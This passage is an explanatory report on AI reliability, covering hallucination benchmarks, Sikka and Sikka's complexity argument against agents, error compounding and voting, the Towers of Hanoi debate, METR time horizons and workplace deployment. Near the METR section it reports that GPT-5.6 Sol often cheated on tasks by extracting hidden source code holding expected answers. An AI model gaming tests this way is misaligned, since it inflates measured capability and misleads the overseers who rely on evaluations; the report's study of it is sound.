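| Since October 2026, harder version | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 |

When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to be wrong than right. Scores have risen since then, mostly because models know more. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's lead in June mainly to higher accuracy, and noted that larger models tend to be more accurate on this test, among those that are openly available.

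Models have not improved as steadily at declining to answer when they are unsure. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September and found that it answered more questions than Claude Fable 5. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Claude Opus 4.8 had, and that its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

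Google's models changed far more, and in the opposite direction. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in late 2025. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4%. The questions changed in between, but harder questions alone would not make a model decline more often, so most of the drop must come from changes in the models. The drop is the best evidence so far that developers can train a leading model to decline when it doesn't know, and therefore against reading (d). It doesn't show whether Google was responding to leaderboards, customers or something else.

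AA-Omniscience doesn't go back to 2024, so the longer trend has to come from other tests. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. SimpleQA results suggest a similar improvement in knowledge. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test, rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Kalai and colleagues criticise this habit of reporting only accuracy. It doesn't show how often either model gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer, and Gemini 3 Pro seldom declined.

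### Developers' own figures

Developers publish hallucination rates too, usually in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. These rates are often much lower than Artificial Analysis's figures, and outsiders find them hard to interpret.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra shows the difficulty of measuring hallucination rates. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026, *Fortune*) reports that the first version of the announcement, on 3 September, gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A version from later that afternoon gave 2% and 9.4%, but the original numbers were back by the following evening. OpenAI responded that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best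 estimate.

A two-point variation is unimportant for a score near 70%, but it halves a rate of 4%. The lower hallucination rates get, the more readers need to know how many questions the test had and how the developer marked the answers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about this test and left out even the number of questions. The announcement also said that its scores were the best achieved at any level of reasoning effort, which ordinary users may not get.

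Both versions of the announcement show GPT-6 Astra making far fewer false statements than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that improvement is probably real. But the 4.2% from OpenAI's test can't be compared with Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% from Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis uses questions chosen for their difficulty and reports wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right. OpenAI's test may do neither. Comparable figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are hard to find.

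Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a more transparent measure, a net score that gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an error, much like AA-Omniscience's. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than accuracy but object that it encourages guessing whenever a model is more than 50% sure, which is too low a bar for some uses.

### Answers with search

All the AA-Omniscience figures describe models answering from memory, but most chatbots can search the web. Search lets a model read the answer in a text instead of recalling a fact it may never have stored. This should help most with the rare facts on which base models do worst, since a search engine can still find a date that appears in only one obituary.

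Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, scores answers from memory and answers with search separately. Gemini 3 Pro got about 76% of the memory questions right and about 84% of the search questions. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made 35% fewer errors from memory and 55% fewer with search, so it improved more at finding and using information than at remembering it.

The eight-point gap does not measure how much search would help on a given question, because the two parts contain different questions and the search questions were meant to be hard to answer without looking things up. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* adds that the benchmark treats Wikipedia as correct for the memory questions, and that Google both created the benchmark and ranked first on it.

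Even with search, the error rate is still about 16%, partly for reasons outside the model. A page can be wrong or out of date, and corrupted documents sharply lowered accuracy in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Some answers can't be found at all, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public. When a search turns up nothing, the model still has to choose between guessing and saying "I don't know".

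## The argument that agents cannot do or check complex tasks

A language model may fail because it lacks a fact, but it may also fail when the question contains everything it needs. *Hallucination Stations* (2025), by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, and his son Varin, deals with the second case. The Sikkas argue that some tasks take more computation than a language model performs, so agents built on such models must fail at them, and a second agent cannot reliably check the result.

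### The argument and its three examples

A transformer compares each token in its input with the others. If the prompt has N tokens and the model represents each one by d numbers, these comparisons take about N²·d operations. The total depends on the prompt's length, not its difficulty, so two 17-token prompts get the same amount of computation even if one is a question about the capital of France and the other is a hard puzzle.

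Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a task by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. The time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, states that computers can solve more problems if they have enough extra time. For example, there are problems that a computer can solve in about n³ steps but not in about n². Sikka and Sikka infer that a model cannot be carrying out a task that needs more than its N²·d operations, whatever it writes in response. They give three examples:

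- **Listing strings.** Given n different tokens, list every string of k tokens. There are nᵏ of them.
- **Multiplying matrices.** A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications.
- **Checking a route.** One agent proposes the shortest round trip through 20 cities, and another agent checks whether it really is the shortest. Comparing every possible route would mean going through 19!/2 of them, or about 61 quadrillion.

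The premise is right about a single pass through the model, although N²·d leaves out most of the computation on short prompts. A model with three billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or roughly 100 billion operations for 17 tokens. For the same 17 tokens, with d at 3,000, N²·d is less than a million. A large enough task would still exceed what one pass can do, but the limit may be far above what most everyday requests need.

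### One pass and many passes

N²·d is the number of operations needed to read the prompt and produce one token. A model makes one pass for every token it writes, so writing T tokens takes roughly (N + T)²·d operations for the comparisons. If a model reads 100 tokens and writes 9,900, that is about 10,000 times the computation needed to read the prompt. The total can also differ between questions of the same length, because a model can write more when a problem is harder, as o1-preview did with improbable cipher messages.

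This undermines the first example. A model that lists strings makes at least one pass for each string, so its computation grows with the list. The obstacle is the list's length, since there are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters, more than any model could write or any person could read. Someone who only wants to know how many there are can get the answer immediately from the formula nᵏ. Listing all the strings is one way to count them, but the computation it takes doesn't show how hard the counting is.

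The paper's own formula contradicts its matrix example. Writing two n-by-n matrices into the prompt takes at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is always more than the n³ multiplications the schoolbook method needs. For two ten-by-ten matrices, N² is at least 40,000, compared with 1,000 multiplications. A model may still multiply the matrices wrongly, but not because it has too few operations.

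The hierarchy theorem doesn't close these gaps, because it proves that hard problems exist but not that any particular task is one of them. Its proof, another diagonal argument, constructs an artificial problem on which every program that runs within a given time limit gets at least one answer wrong. To apply the theorem to matrices, Sikka and Sikka would have to show that no method of multiplying them is fast enough. The schoolbook method is not the fastest known, since Volker Strassen found one in 1969 that needs only about n^2.81 steps.

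### What written-out steps add

How much can a model compute by writing out steps? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the answer depends on the number of steps:

| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What a suitable transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot solve some simple sequential problems, such as whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
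| About log n | Slightly more, but still not the network problem |
| About n | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking whether a switch is on or off after a series of flips |
| About n² | The network problem |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

The negative results in the first two rows rest on standard conjectures in complexity theory.

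In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token recording the symbol the machine wrote, the direction it moved and its new internal state. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then looks up the last symbol written there. A computation of t steps therefore takes t tokens, plus those needed to write the answer.

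Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a limit in the other direction. Ignoring small factors, a transformer that writes T tokens can do no more than a Turing machine can in (N + T)² steps. A transformer limited to a fixed number of tokens therefore cannot do some tasks, and the same is true of any computer with a fixed time limit. This is an accurate version of Sikka and Sikka's claim.

The positive results show only that suitable weights exist for idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this doesn't guarantee training will find those weights.

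A Turing machine is also slow, because it must move along its tape to reach a stored symbol, while a real computer can jump straight to it. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* that certain kinds of transformer can avoid most of this delay. If an ordinary program takes t steps, these transformers need about t tokens times a factor that grows only as the square of a logarithm. Imitating the program through a Turing machine could take about t² tokens.

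Other researchers have tested whether real models can imitate any computer. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) found a prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a system that can run any program. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) did the same with a Llama 4 model and 1,857 rules. They conclude that inherent computational limits can't explain the failures others have reported.

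Sikka and Sikka's argument is about time, so that conclusion doesn't answer it. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, but it may take far too long. Lewandowski and colleagues also found that untrained models, whose internal numbers are random, could apply all the rules once the researchers had found a suitable code for the symbols. The test therefore shows very little about whether a model is good at anything.

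### The reply on reasoning models

Sikka and Sikka anticipate the objection about written-out steps and give two reasons why their argument still applies to reasoning models. The first is that a single reasoning step may still need more computation than one pass provides. But a model can break a large step into smaller ones, and every step in the Turing machine construction is tiny.

Their second reason is stronger. They argue that models are allowed far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks, and they cite tests in which reasoning models failed at the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Comparing all the routes through the 20 cities at one token each would take 61 quadrillion tokens. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that the mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 took very roughly 1 million to 20 million tokens each.

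A better method helps, but perhaps not enough. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a way to find the shortest route by building it up from the best routes through fewer cities. It takes about n²·2ⁿ steps for n cities, or about 420 million for 20 cities. A model that wrote out every step would still need at least 20 times as many tokens as the upper end of the earlier estimate.

An agent that can run code doesn't have to write out the steps. It can write Held and Karp's method as a short program whose length doesn't depend on the number of cities. An ordinary computer can then carry out the 420 million simple steps in seconds. The agent would have performed the computation, so its correct answer would not be a hallucination even under Sikka and Sikka's broad definition. The model could still write the wrong program or misread the output, but testing can find these errors.

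An agent that can run code still faces complexity limits. With 60 cities, the same method would take about 130,000 years at a billion steps per second. Other exact methods are much faster on many real maps, and a delivery company will usually accept a route that is close to the shortest. A human planner with the same computer would face the same remaining limits.

Sikka and Sikka concede that several LLMs working together can do more than one can alone. This considerably weakens their conclusion about agents, because an agent already calls its model many times. A hundred calls to one model can use as much computation as one call to each of a hundred copies.

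### Finding an answer and checking it

The claim about checking has a further problem, which is that many answers are much easier to check than to find. Matrix multiplication is an example. Suppose an agent reports that the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices A and B is C. The schoolbook method would need a billion multiplications to confirm this. A quicker test, which Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, uses a random column x of zeros and ones:

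1. Multiply B by x, then multiply A by the result.
2. Multiply C by x.
3. Reject C if the two results differ.

This takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, each trial has at least a 50% chance of exposing the error, so 20 trials, each with a new random column, would miss it less than once in a million times. Together they take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the billion the schoolbook method needs.

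How hard a route is to check depends on the claim made about it. To check that a route visits all 20 cities and is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, an agent needs only to read the list of cities and add up 20 distances. No known method can quickly prove, for every map, that no shorter route exists. Sikka and Sikka chose this harder claim, which doesn't represent agents' work in general. Even so, for 20 cities, the checking agent can verify it by running Held and Karp's program itself.

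The argument is right that a second model is a poor safeguard if it only reads the first model's answer and gives an opinion in one pass. An agent's developer can often replace that opinion with a program that checks the answer.

### The exchange in *Wired*

The paper got little attention until January 2026, when *Wired* discussed it in *The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up*. Vishal Sikka told the magazine, "There is no way they can be reliable." He agreed that people should forget about agents running nuclear power plants, but said agents might save time on filing papers if people accept some mistakes.

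The article also included several counterarguments from the industry. Coding agents had become popular in 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just reported progress in reducing hallucinations. Tudor Achim, a co-founder of the start-up Harmonic, thought most models were already intelligent enough to work out a travel booking. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, translates a model's output into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The article noted that this method would not work for something like a history essay.

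Both men had a commercial interest in the argument, since Sikka runs Vianai, which provides AI services, and Achim's company sells verified output. But their positions are closer than the headlines suggested. In The AI Report's *the math proof that was wrong for 2 years*, Achim argues that the real problem with hallucinations is being unable to verify output, and that AI should never check its own work. Sikka told *Wired* that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations".

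That last remark appears in Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, an article for the website Futurism. The remark contradicts the article's title, since agents have such components. Sikka limits the result to what he calls a "pure LLM", which few companies would deploy as an agent.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

By the end of 2026, AI had produced some very complex work that computers had checked. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm every step. They announced this a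 day after the proof appeared, although the headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the proof "unreadable to humans".

Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. OpenAI released a Lean proof that a counterexample exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that this proof does not cover the accompanying papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many counterexamples. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, adds that only one of OpenAI's two arguments for the main result has a Lean proof so far.

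These results refute the broad claim that systems built on LLMs cannot carry out complex tasks or have them reliably checked. They also show why the computation in one pass is the wrong measure of what these systems can do. Even at one token per line, a model would need 17 million passes to write out the Riemann proof. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve another major problem in September. Lean did the checking, so it didn't depend on a second model's opinion. Lean only has to follow the steps it is given, which is far easier than finding them.

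The proofs do not refute the complexity limit. Complexity theory describes how the work grows as a problem gets larger, whereas each of these proofs settles a single question. Nobody had shown that proving the Riemann hypothesis required more computation than a model could perform, so the proof doesn't contradict any theorem. Many hard problems also remain unsolved. Leech and colleagues report that the model behind OpenAI's October release was given about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372, 42% of which came with complete Lean proofs. It may have failed on the others because they need far more computation, or because it didn't find a necessary idea.

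The model also had human help with the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power they used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). An agent with a smaller budget and no expert to guide it might not have found the proof.

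Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". That includes a good deal of programming, but a test needs an exact statement of what counts as success. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. The Lean community did this for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had already stated precisely. A request to plan a good business trip includes no exact definition of success. A program can check that the flights connect and the total is within budget, but not that the plan is what the traveller wanted.

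## How errors add up over an agent's steps

A model that can do every step of a long task still has many chances to make a mistake. An agent planning a trip may read dozens of web pages, compare prices and fill in forms, and one wrong date can spoil the result. This suggests an argument against agents that doesn't rely on complexity theory: with enough steps, even a low error rate makes failure almost certain.

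### The compounding formula

If an agent gets each step wrong with probability p, and nothing repairs its errors, the probability that it completes n steps without a mistake is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of steps | 1% error per step | 0.1% error per step | 0.01% error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |

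Critics have used this arithmetic to argue that language models are unreliable by design. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 slide by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributes a similar argument to a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* applies the formula to agents, warning that if each step is 95% reliable, twenty steps in a row succeed only 36% of the time.

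The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that the errors are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. The last assumption is often false. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and fix the faulty line.

Sinha and colleagues also point out that, by this formula, small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. An agent has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 at 0.1%. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets it complete tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on an ordinary test.

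### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary in which five-letter words stood for numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

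The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the record was fully correct, but they made more mistakes as the share of wrong totals rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. It fits how models learn to predict text, since a record full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

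Under the compounding formula, a task fails at the first mistake, so self-conditioning does not change the formula's results. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where an agent could recover from a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, which were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier total in the record was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting older turns from the record helped models that did not reason, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on those turns.

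The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Comparable figures for late-2026 models are hard to find.

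Agents sometimes repeat their mistakes on more realistic tasks too. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures and estimated that a pattern like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of those on GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, 33% of those in a simulated online shop, and 48% of those on simulated household tasks. In one case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates depend on the researchers' judgement, and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it has found no better approach.

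### Catching errors by voting

An agent can reduce its errors by doing each step several times. Suppose it asks for three independent answers, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and accepts the majority answer. In the worst case, where wrong answers always agree with each other, the majority is wrong whenever two or three of the answers are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

With three votes per step, a 10% error rate falls to 2.8%. A 1% error rate falls to about 0.03%, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 97%.

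Voting helps much less when the answers share mistakes. Suppose half of the 10% error rate comes from steps that the model gets wrong in the same way every time, and the other half is random. Three votes then leave an error rate of about 5.8%, and no number of votes can bring it below 5%.

Repeated answers from one model often share mistakes, as Kelly and colleagues showed in a test of easy problems. Sinha and colleagues also found that taking a majority vote among answers Gemma3-12B gave without reasoning improved its results only slightly, far less than letting it reason did.

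### The Towers of Hanoi

Much of the debate about long tasks has centred on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,048,575 for twenty. A simple rule gives the next move at every point, so adding disks makes the task longer without making any single move much harder.

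In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models failed at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle once it had more than a few disks. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time, but its accuracy was close to zero from about eight disks. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The models also wrote less reasoning as they neared the puzzle size at which they failed, although most were well below their output limit. The researchers suggested that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

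Compounding alone doesn't explain such a steep fall. If Claude completed 31 moves correctly 95% of the time, the same error rate per move would let it complete 255 moves correctly about 66% of the time. Its error rate also wasn't steady. It made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake before move 50 with twelve.

Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied the same month that the test measured models' willingness to write out long lists. One model had stopped partway, writing that it did so "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit in Apple's experiment leaves room for a twelve-disk solution but not a thirteen-disk one. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, so the limit can't explain those failures, and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could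 write.

When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the fifteen-disk solution, the models usually wrote a correct one, although there were too few trials to give a precise success rate. The program is short and well known. Writing it shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out thousands of moves itself.

Lawsen also found that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. This was a serious mistake in the test, but it doesn't explain all the failures, because Claude also failed a smaller version that can be solved in 11 moves.

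### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, a system built on a small model solved the twenty-disk puzzle with all 1,048,575 moves correct. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, and gave it no tools. Their system works as follows:

1. Each request to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the solution method, the positions of the disks and the previous move, but no longer history that could fill up with mistakes.
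2. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these are signs that the model is confused.
3. It keeps asking for answers until one of them is three votes ahead of every other.

If p is the chance of a wrong answer, and all wrong answers are the same, the chance that the right one gets k votes ahead first is

(1 − p)ᵏ / ((1 − p)ᵏ + pᵏ).

With a 1% error rate and a required lead of three votes, about one move in a million would be wrong, and the system would solve the whole puzzle about a third of the time. A lead of four would raise that to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was lower, around one in a thousand for answers of normal length, and a lead of three was enough.

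The errors were partly correlated. In the full run, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding long or badly formatted answers removed some of the correlated errors.

The experiment refutes the claim that a small error rate per step means every long task will fail, but it doesn't show that most tasks can be handled this way. The researchers supplied the method, which divides the puzzle into moves that each have one correct answer. They leave open whether important real problems can be divided so finely. An agent planning a trip has to work out the steps itself, and two good answers may differ in wording or substance, which makes votes hard to count.

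### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays experts to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed 50% or 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is the time a person would need, not the time the agent spends working.

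Metavert took these estimates from METR's data in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
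| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% figure runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

These results don't fit the compounding formula well. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of error, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. That would put Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 3.9 hours, but METR estimates it at 70 minutes. Across the table, the 80% horizon ranges from about a tenth to a quarter of the 50% horizon.

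A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, although the compounding formula implies that the longer tasks offer fifteen times as many chances to fail.

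METR gives no time horizon for 99% success, which would be more useful for unsupervised work. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the estimate. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and a program can score the work.

Cheating makes the newest models even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

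*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The models presumably succeed at these week-long tasks 50% of the time, the rate METR usually uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

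The update also included work that a program can't easily score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Voting and automatic checks are hardest to apply to this kind of work.

### Succeeding every time

A company that gives an agent the same job every day needs to know how likely it is to succeed every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore measures the share of tasks that an agent completes on all of its attempts. This share can be much lower than the average success rate. Suppose an agent tries each task three times and succeeds on 80% of attempts overall. If it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, it completes 80% of tasks on all three attempts. If its failures are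 random and equally likely on every task, it does so on only about 51%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on every task, using the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Across two years of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately in customer service and barely at all on GAIA. The agents usually coped well with technical faults such as a failed tool, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

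Part of the lack of progress may come from how the researchers measure consistency. For each task, they compute (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. An agent that fails all five times scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. A model can therefore become much more useful while its consistency score falls. This may also help explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones on consistency. Still, the low scores show that many tasks had mixed results, which is a problem for anyone who needs the agent to work every time.

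Some failures recur on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks where the right decision may be to proceed, change course or stop. On the tasks that called for a change of course, only 2 of 13 agents got every decision right on all three attempts for even one task. The best result, from a version of GPT-5.6, was 11% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent on the tasks where it should stop. If it solved one of those tasks once, it solved it all three times.

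## What this means for putting agents to work

An agent that succeeds on most attempts can still be useful if its failures do little harm or someone catches them in time. People who distrust agents and people who sell them disagree mainly about how much checking agents need.

Williams and Huckle recommend human judgement in high-stakes work, continuous monitoring for failures and regular testing on new problems. Xu and colleagues want "fences", a list of critical tasks that nobody should fully automate with an LLM. They say their rule against unaided safety-critical decisions follows from their theorem, but the theorem applies equally to a pocket calculator. Their better reason is that decisions about human life call for empathy and ethical judgement, which may be impossible to compute.

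Those who disagree point out that employees make mistakes too, and that companies deal with this by checking important work and limiting what each person may do alone. They argue that an agent with a known, low error rate is likewise acceptable wherever its errors do little harm or are easy to catch.

Epoch AI has applied this reasoning to its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) removed basic chart-making from their test of AI models because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Occasional failures are tolerable there because an employee can spot a bad chart at a glance and ask for another, but they would be unacceptable in a payment system.

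The rest of the study is less encouraging. Six models were given 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the work 65% automated, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round, with newer models, none of the six met the employee standard.

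Most of these failures were different in kind from miscounting letters. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the gaps in Claude Fable 5.2's ability are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. This is one experienced user's impression, and the model still gives false answers to about 12% of Artificial Analysis's hard factual questions when it can't search. But the impression fits Epoch's finding that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at those requiring judgement.

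The comparison with employees also has two weaknesses. A manager who has seen someone do difficult work well can usually trust them with easy work, but can't safely assume the same of a model. And employees tend to make different mistakes, while every copy of a model may make the same one. A clerk who is wrong about refunds might mislead only their own customers, but a chatbot could repeat the error to everyone who asks.

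### Failures outside the laboratory

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not give the reduction after a trip, and Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, reasoning that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether a page or a chatbot supplies it. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

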